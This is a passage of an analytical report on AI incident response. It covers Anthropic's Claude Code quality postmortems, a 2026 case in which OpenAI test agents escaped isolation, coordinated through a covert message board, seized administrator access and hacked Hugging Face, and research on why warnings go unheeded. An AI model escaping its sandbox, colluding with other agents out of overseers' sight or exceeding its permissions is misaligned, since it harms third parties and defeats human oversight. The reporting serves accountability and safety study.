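The users who complained saw more failures than average because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. With the invented failure rates, a person stuck on such a server would see about six failures in 20 answers instead of the usual one. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

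If staff requests were routed like everyone else's, an employee trying to confirm a complaint in early August would have had a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a wrong server on each separate attempt. Over 100 such attempts, the chance of reaching one at least once would have been only 55 percent.

A larger test might not have solved the problem either, because a test that never reaches the faulty server will miss the fault no matter how many questions it contains. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch faults like the routing error. This suggests that the earlier evaluations did not regularly take the same path as users' requests.

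The other two promises were evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and faster tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He thought the company was just relying more on evaluations. His criticism was fair for the word-selection bug, because a unit test could check the faulty operation directly. A unit test would have been less likely to catch the routing error, which depended on how the whole system handled live traffic.

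### Three product changes in the spring of 2026

Claude Code is a tool in which Claude writes and edits software for a programmer. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of Claude's work in Claude Code and two related products. The models had not changed, and neither had the API, which lets other companies' software use them directly.

| Date of release | Change | Purpose | Date of reversal or fix | Days in use |
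|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default "reasoning effort", from high to medium | Shorter waits | 7 April | 34 |
| 26 March | Removal of Claude's older reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster and cheaper resumption | 10 April | 15 |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less | Shorter output | 20 April | 4 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately made medium the default setting for reasoning effort, which determines how long Claude works on a problem before answering. At the high setting, Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic told users this was the reason for the change. The company's tests had shown that the medium setting was much faster but slightly less capable, and it misjudged how much that loss would matter.

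Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. Many people never change a default, so leaving it there was poor evidence that they preferred it. After more complaints, Anthropic made high the default again.

The second change contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, which lets it see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing the task that way. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made each request take more computation, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

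The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

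The postmortem doesn't give the size of that evaluation or its margin of error. A single bad result among many evaluations can easily be luck, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Even if the drop was luck, the company lost little by removing the instruction.

The narrower tests may have missed the drop because they measured the wrong things. Anthropic says in a guide for developers that its first evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision, and that it added evaluations of more complex behavior later. An instruction to write less would, if anything, have raised scores on a test of concision.

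### Why staff did not see what users saw

Many technology companies have employees use their products every day to notice faults early. This works only if employees use the same version as customers. At Anthropic, some staff used versions of Claude Code with features the company was still testing, while customers had the public version.

Two unrelated experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used.

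The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a quick test would not produce. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff all missed it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If the bug cannot occur in the version that employees use, additional reports from satisfied employees are not evidence that customers are unaffected.

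Stella Laurenzo, a customer, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions by the tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms fit the faults it describes. Such an audit follows the same sort of work over time, so it avoids much of the dilution in company-wide averages.

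Other outside figures were less helpful. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, the chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52 percent of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. A manager at Anthropic could have used these figures to support either alarm or calm. They measured different things, and Veracode's comparison of models provides little evidence about a fault in Claude Code.

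Anthropic credited the users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce. Staff cannot tell which of the three causes is behind a complaint that Claude "feels worse", but a report that Claude forgets its plan after the user takes a lunch break points almost directly to the second.

### What users suspected, and what Anthropic denied

In both years, many users thought Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation in August 2025 that the company was throttling its models or had quietly changed them. On 9 September, Anthropic responded in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand or other factors. In its postmortem eight days later, the company repeated the denial and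 blamed the bugs alone.

No public evidence contradicts that explanation for 2025. The three bugs account for the symptoms, and an attempt to save money would not plausibly have produced stray Thai characters. Users correctly noticed a decline but probably guessed wrong about its cause, as is common with complaints from outside an organization. A wrong guess about the cause was no reason to discount the decline they had observed.

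The denial was harder to accept in 2026. Nolan reports that before the postmortem, Anthropic's representatives first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then attributed the trouble to changes made for users' benefit. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". The second explanation was partly true, since the company had announced the lower reasoning effort. But a partly true explanation can make a second fault harder to notice, because new complaints seem to be about the change already explained.

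Anthropic also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning mainly to cut its own costs and was using shorter waits as an excuse. The cost motive is plausible, and the postmortem mentions making sessions cheaper to resume, though it presents this as a saving for users. Even if Anthropic wanted to cut costs, nothing suggests that it intended the bug that made the product forgetful.

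The lower default is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the April postmortem that "We never intentionally degrade our models." Anthropic had knowingly chosen a setting that was slightly less capable in its own tests. The statement is true if "models" means the underlying systems, which had not changed, but a customer who got worse answers from Claude Code would hardly care about the distinction.

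Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic did deliberately weaken a model for some requests. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on work that could help build rival AI models. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the technical document published with the model, that these limits would "not be visible to the user" (Constantin (2026), *Claude Fable 5 curbs*). It estimated that they affected about 0.03 percent of traffic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*). Researchers objected, and by 11 June Anthropic was backing away from hiding the limits (Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*), though it kept the limits themselves.

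The limits do not show that the earlier denials were false, because they had nothing to do with server load and Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card. But they conflicted with the broad wording of the April denial, and they made later complaints harder to interpret. A researcher who gets an unusually poor answer now has to consider a deliberate restriction as well as a bug or bad luck. At 0.03 percent of traffic, the limits' effect would be far more diluted than the routing bug's was at first.

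### Which remedies carried over

Anthropic's second group of faults began seven months after the first, and less than six months after the first postmortem. The two groups had different technical causes, so the recurrence does not mean that the company failed to fix the old bugs. A fairer test of its response is whether the remedies it promised in 2025 could have caught the 2026 faults.

| Remedy promised in 2025 | Lower reasoning effort | Repeated loss of reasoning | Instruction to write less |
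|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | No, because tests had already shown a small loss | Only if they included sessions idle for over an hour | Yes, if they covered enough kinds of work |
| Continuous evaluations on live systems | No, for the same reason | Only if they used the public Claude Code after an idle hour | Yes, if they used Claude Code's own system prompt |
| Faster investigation of user reports | Perhaps an earlier reversal | Yes | Perhaps |

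The remedies Anthropic adopted in 2025 mostly concerned the systems that run the models, and they may have worked there. In 2025 the company took weeks to find the faults in these systems, but in 2026 it could immediately confirm that they and the API were healthy. Anthropic does not credit the new monitoring for this, though that would be a reasonable explanation. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so a test sent straight to the model would not have revealed them.

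Of the remedies in the first postmortem, more sensitive evaluations should have helped most in the second incident. A broader set of evaluations detected the harm from the instruction to write less, but Anthropic ran it only after the release. Efforts to investigate faster also seem to have fallen short. Both postmortems describe user reports that were hard to distinguish from normal variation, tests that did not reproduce the problems, and overlapping changes that affected different users at different times. The later reasoning bug lasted 15 days and the earlier routing bug about 30, which might be an improvement, but two cases are too few to tell.

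In 2026 Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also go out gradually, after a "soak period" in which the company watches them for longer. The evaluations address the third fault. A gradual release of the lower default reasoning effort could have brought in complaints before it reached everyone.

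These promises address the reasoning bug less well. Staff who tested the public version also missed it, because of the display experiment. Anthropic regarded the change that caused the bug as a simple efficiency improvement, so the company might not have used the slower release meant for changes that could reduce capability.

Anthropic also plans to give its automated code reviewer more context. When engineers reran the reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change was faulty, and they did not publish how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

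Anthropic did not commit in either postmortem to undoing a recent change when complaints reach a certain level. Its staff would still normally have to find a cause before undoing a change, as they did in both years except when they rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

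## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026: warnings seen and judged not to need a stop

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found AI agents misbehaving in a security test. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own with software tools.) The staff identified the test and advised that it did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents in further runs of the same test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

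Most of the public evidence comes from two documents that OpenAI released on 26 August, a long technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both contain far more about the agents than about the staff. The technical report covers the June decision in one sentence, and the timeline in the shorter account leaves it out.

### What staff saw between May and July

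The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but it gave them a shared service called Artifactory for installing software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. OpenAI calls this a message board.

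| Date in 2026 | Who saw it | What they saw | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said | Apparently did not alert the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Agents searching the network and using the message board | Activity from a hacking test | Advised that the test could continue |
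| 4–5 July | Incident responders | An Artifactory outage, then signs of a takeover | A compromise of Artifactory | Closed the known routes and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 7–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July | – | – |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | A possible risk to OpenAI's data | Asked Hugging Face about that data |
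| 19 July | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Unexpected model behavior with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders at both companies | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders | Blocked the test; OpenAI told the public the next day |

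These events look like a sequence partly because OpenAI pieced them together afterwards. At the time, different people saw different parts, and nobody noticed some of them. On 26 May, agents used publicly exposed access tokens to set up a program on Hugging Face's site that relayed their internet requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, and it has not said whether the internal team noticed it. It was at least a near miss, since agents had used strangers' credentials at the company that other agents would later attack.

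The late-May observation may have been the most valuable signal. On 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model, according to Willison's notes on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. A model of that description later drove the break-in. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Training rewards whatever gets a task done, so an agent that succeeded through a forbidden route could become more likely to try one again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply.

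If the team's observation had led OpenAI to close the board before 11 June, the model might not have learned to use such a board. This is an inference, and agents might have found another channel. But AI training differs from the earlier cases because a model can learn from misbehavior that nobody corrects, while one burned O-ring did not make the next more likely to burn.

### The decision of 27 June

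The June alert came from a monitoring tool that detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The warning got further than Knight Capital's e-mails because people investigated it, but they decided it was not serious enough to stop the run.

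It is unclear who decided not to stop the evaluation run. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined this. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the final say. OpenAI has not said whom the staff advised, whether that person agreed, or what reasons they gave.

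We can only infer why the staff judged that the warnings didn't require a stop, but there are plausible reasons. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack software, so a port sweep may have looked like a model interpreting its assignment a little too broadly. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards to see what the models could do. Agents also look for shortcuts all the time, and most are harmless, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI calls the July events the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization, so the staff had no earlier disaster to compare this with. The company has not published how many similar alerts its staff rightly dismissed.

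This explanation fits the port sweep better than the message board. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and testing its hacking ability did not require contact with agents in other runs. The network was also supposed to be closed. Whatever the agents were trying to do, staff had evidence that both conditions had failed, which was at least a reason to doubt the test results.

OpenAI had more evidence available internally. The day before the alert, agents had taken control of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. Responders found an unauthorized account when they examined the service on 5 July, so a similar check on 27 June would probably have found one too. The internal team had also seen forbidden internet access a month earlier. OpenAI has not said how closely the June responders examined Artifactory or whether they knew about the team's observations.

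An invented calculation shows why it matters that the evidence was scattered. Suppose that 1 in 50 tests of this kind leads to a serious breakout, so the odds are 1 to 49. Suppose also that each of three observations (forbidden internet access, a message board and an unauthorized administrator) is five times as likely before a serious breakout as in a harmless test. Someone who knows about only one of them should estimate the probability of a breakout as:

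5 / (5 + 49) ≈ 9%

Someone who knows about all three should estimate it as:

5³ / (5³ + 49) ≈ 72%

The calculation treats the observations as independent, but they probably were not, since one successful workaround can lead to the next. The true figure is therefore probably lower than 72 percent. Even so, three groups could each have judged their own evidence reasonably while the company as a whole had good grounds for alarm.

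### What authority and criteria the staff had

In August, OpenAI promised to define which behaviors require escalation, specify which teams must respond, and clarify who can pause, stop or restart a run. These promises suggest that the AI Safety Incident Response Plan it already had in June gave staff little guidance on misbehaving agents. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder might reasonably ask whether an outsider had broken in or whether customers' data was at risk, and on 27 June the answer to both questions was apparently no.

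The staff may also have lacked a good way to stop the tests. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt tests company-wide by type of test or agent. After it linked its models to the break-in on 20 July, it took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models. It then found another version running and shut that down on 29 July. Ending a single run was presumably much easier, but a responder who doubted a whole class of tests had no quick way to stop them all.

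All three alerts came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July), when on-call staff often have fewer colleagues to consult. This may have played a small part, though nothing published shows that it affected their judgment.

A pause would probably have caused little disruption, since OpenAI was able to tolerate a short interruption in July, resuming its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after it took Artifactory offline. But a pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing. The break-in came from new runs that started after OpenAI had repaired Artifactory, so ending the June run alone would not have prevented it.

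OpenAI did stop another model around this time. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that the company used internally for long, open-ended tasks. When monitoring revealed unauthorized actions, OpenAI halted access, studied the failures, wrote new tests based on them and then restored limited use. OpenAI may have responded differently in the Hugging Face incident because an unauthorized action is harder to recognize in a hacking test, where it can look like part of the assignment, than when a model is doing mathematics.

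### A repair that left the behavior alone

Late on Saturday 4 July, heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. WIRED noted that the company had not explained the delay.

The problem began as an infrastructure fault, and OpenAI briefly treated it as one. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorized user, unfamiliar plug-ins and changed settings. They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, OpenAI removed a shared password from new work, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

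These repairs were all sensible, and they all dealt with how the agents had got in. None of the published measures dealt with why agents in a test had tried to take over a company service, or how they had shared what they learned. Treating the event as a compromised service probably made the agents' behavior look like a side issue, though this is an inference. Once the service was secure, the incident appeared to be over. Knight Capital's narrow fix after its 2011 trading error had the same weakness.

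The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so investigators could still have read the messages, but the leaders of incident response did not know the messages existed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that the team had been unaware of the agents' covert communication and that its theory that day was "wildly different" from what it knew by August. Yet on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the July incident began. When WIRED asked why the information had not reached Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

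The new Artifactory came online early on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, which would have reassured anyone checking the repair. Agents had internet access again less than two days after the rebuild. By 8 July they had also started a new message board, using a method the repair had not covered.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called what followed a "stunning turn of events".

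On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. The alert concerned attacks that agents were by then making on OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. While tracing these attacks, responders found an outside account where agents had stored files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory.

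OpenAI says it detected the misbehavior, but its monitoring caught a later attack on a different target. If the agents had become inactive after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned what had happened only from Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

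Even the July alert did not lead to an immediate stop. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI storage service and gained further control of the company's research systems.

Other companies had trouble noticing such activity too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly let a Meta model reach the internet during a test, and that the model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictitious target. Anthropic blamed the same mistake for three cases involving its own models. When a contractor runs the test, a warning may have to pass from the contractor to the developer before anyone with authority over the model hears about it.

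### The employees' e-mails

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the break-in. In e-mails the newspaper saw, they said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to find out how capable the models were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

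According to a longer summary of the article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), the employees said OpenAI took no additional precautions. They also said that staff had raised concerns about the tests for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI was improving its practices but recognized it had to move faster. He also said it had slowed some of its AI development. As reported, he did not dispute the e-mails or explain the executives' answer.

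OpenAI's own findings support the employees' central point. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") for signs of misconduct. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Like Robbie Miller, who asked for a second person in Uber's cars, the employees had identified a missing protection in their e-mails, though they probably could not have predicted this particular failure.

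The published accounts do not give the date of the e-mails or show whether they proposed a specific remedy. These details affect how harshly to judge the executives. If the e-mails were sent before late May, the executives had to weigh a general worry against a release schedule. If they were sent later, the company already had evidence of agents getting around their restrictions. Either way, the reported answer was about the schedule, and a decision-maker can give that answer to any warning without considering whether the warning is right.

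凤凰网 also describes outside researchers who had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey responded with a disparaging comment in a shared chat channel and later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said his team's report of another flaw made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. These reports concerned ordinary software flaws, so they are only indirect evidence of how OpenAI handles misbehaving models, but they suggest that personal contacts sometimes worked better than its official channel.

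Some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A long history of complaints can make a new one easier to dismiss, particularly if the earlier ones did not end in disaster. There is no direct evidence that the executives thought this way.

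### What OpenAI admitted and promised

OpenAI's two August documents judge the early signals differently. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that an earlier response was possible. The shorter account says that they "should have", which admits that staff or their procedures fell short. It also says that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The facts support this clearer admission, at least for the June alert. Without hindsight, staff could not have known that Hugging Face would be the victim, but they could have seen that agents who were supposed to be isolated were communicating.

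OpenAI's main organizational remedy is to centralize its incident response by adding a procedure for misaligned behavior to its existing response plan. Behaviors that may trigger escalation include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The procedure is meant to bring together safety, security and research staff, who had handled parts of the problem separately. This should help with the main failure between May and July, which was that no one responsible for the response had all the evidence. The technical report says the company "will" establish much of the procedure, and WIRED found that OpenAI had left many details of its wider plans unclear.

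Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but judged it acceptable. The new rule would have called for a pause only if someone had classified the alert as one of the most severe, and the staff who let the test continue evidently did not consider it that serious.

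OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result shows more about how well they recognize this kind of attack than about how well they would recognize others. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will intervene. OpenAI's staff received one two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

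The evidence since August is mixed. In September OpenAI disclosed that a newer model had got past the new protections and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had detected, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. It had given no public example of holding back a model over such concerns after the sycophancy affair. The decision followed two months of intense outside scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how OpenAI would treat the same concerns under less scrutiny.

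### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

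The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted around 14,000 messages and files a day, so the misbehavior was a strong signal by then. OpenAI's staff missed it because they were not looking at the board. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI ended the runs to stop the attack.

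The investigation covers what people knew and decided in much less detail. OpenAI set the review period at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the internal team's observations in May and the alert of 19 July. The June alert fell within those dates, but almost all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. No independent investigator has therefore published an account of the June decision. State officials may eventually produce one. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

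OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. It could remove any nonpublic information from their report, and it commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators could say whether they thought a removal was important, and they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they raised questions and pointed out gaps. These terms seem to have worked fairly well for the narrow subject of how the agents behaved.

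The most specific criticism of the arrangement comes from the investigators, who wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their choices about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their findings. But an investigator who needs a company's goodwill to get access to the next incident has a reason to be gentle about this one, even if the company doesn't pay them.

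Such access also depends on individual employees. By October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that dismissals like theirs weaken accountability to outside organizations. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

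In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) argued that the incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits. An auditor with legal powers could ask for the on-call staff's messages from 27 June, which were outside the scope of the voluntary investigation. The office also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September, was "less monitorable" than earlier models, a problem that better access would not solve. The incident's investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and safety researchers warned that changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder.

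## Why staff withhold warnings, and the channels meant to carry them

Robbie Miller at Uber and the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives put their warnings in writing, but many people who notice a problem never tell anyone who could fix it. Investigators rarely learn of these people because they leave no written record. Researchers have studied this silence through experiments, interviews and surveys, and their findings suggest what a reporting channel must offer before people will use it.

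### What keeps people quiet

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have nothing to fear. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to tell another participant to phone home. Some had heard that the news from home was good, and others that it was bad. Those who had heard bad news were more likely to pass on only the request to call, without mentioning the news. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The students had not caused the bad news, and the recipient had no power over them.

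Awkwardness may partly explain why people are reluctant to give bad news. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologists Bond and Anderson, students took longer to deliver a bad test result than a good one, but only if the recipient could see them. A written channel might therefore help even where nobody fears punishment.

People have more to lose at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had not raised an important issue with a boss. About 30 percent feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, 28 percent worried about damaging a relationship, 25 percent thought that speaking up would change nothing, and 23 percent feared retaliation. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages for employees in general, but these employees cited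 futility about as often as retaliation, and legal protection doesn't help people who stay silent because they expect no response.

In a survey by Mark Keil and his colleagues, software project managers said they biased about 60 percent of their status reports, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. In a 2008 role-playing experiment by Keil and two colleagues, people were more willing to report a serious fault if an outside supplier was to blame for it. Staff at an AI company who report model misbehavior are usually criticizing something they or their colleagues made.

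James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked at beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted and may never have tested. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company and published the results in 2011 with three further studies. They identified five common beliefs:

- A boss will take criticism of a project personally if he or she helped to create it.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
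- Employees should not go over the boss's head.
- They should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to keep quiet, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences.

The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is especially harmful for weak signals, because by the time someone has solid data, the signal is no longer weak. The belief is sometimes correct. Marshall's managers asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify his fears about the cold O-rings, and OpenAI gave its testers' unease less weight than its metrics. A company that wants to hear such concerns has to accept them without proof and help find the proof.

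### When more reports are good news

An earlier study by Edmondson, published in 1996, showed that error counts can be misleading. She compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals, expecting better-led units to make fewer. The recorded rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days. But the units where nurses thought more highly of their manager and team tended to have *more* recorded errors.

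Her explanation was that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. The investigators who collected the figures read patients' charts but also relied on what staff told them. A research assistant who did not know the error rates visited the units and ranked them by how openly people talked about mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

If one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80 percent of them, its record shows 16. If another makes 40 and reports 20 percent, its record shows 8. The second unit looks twice as safe although it makes twice as many errors.

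Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients in the more open units who needed more drugs. More reports can also mean more errors. To tell the difference, an organization needs a second measurement that does not depend on staff willingness to report. An AI company could have reviewers examine a random sample of its agents' work every month. If staff reports double but the sample shows no more misbehavior, people are probably reporting more of what they see, whereas if misbehavior in the sample also doubles, the agents have probably got worse.

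A company that rewards managers for low incident counts gives them a reason to discourage reports. An AI developer that discloses many incidents may therefore be more careful than one that discloses none.

### How aviation made it safe to confess

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

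The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which could not punish them, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

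The system is confidential but not anonymous. People give their names so that analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the name on it. At least two analysts read each report, and if they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes many of the reports in a database anyone can search.

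The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The immunity encourages people to report near misses that nobody else might notice. It also encourages them to report minor slips to protect themselves, so the number of reports about a hazard is a poor measure of how common it is. ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but for many reasons, and nobody can say how much ASRS contributed.

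Immunity would matter less to many AI testers, who have usually broken no rule when a model misbehaves. Their employer is the one with something to fear, so a similar system for AI would probably have to offer some protection to companies as well as individuals. Protecting a company is harder to justify if it was careless.

### California's internal channel

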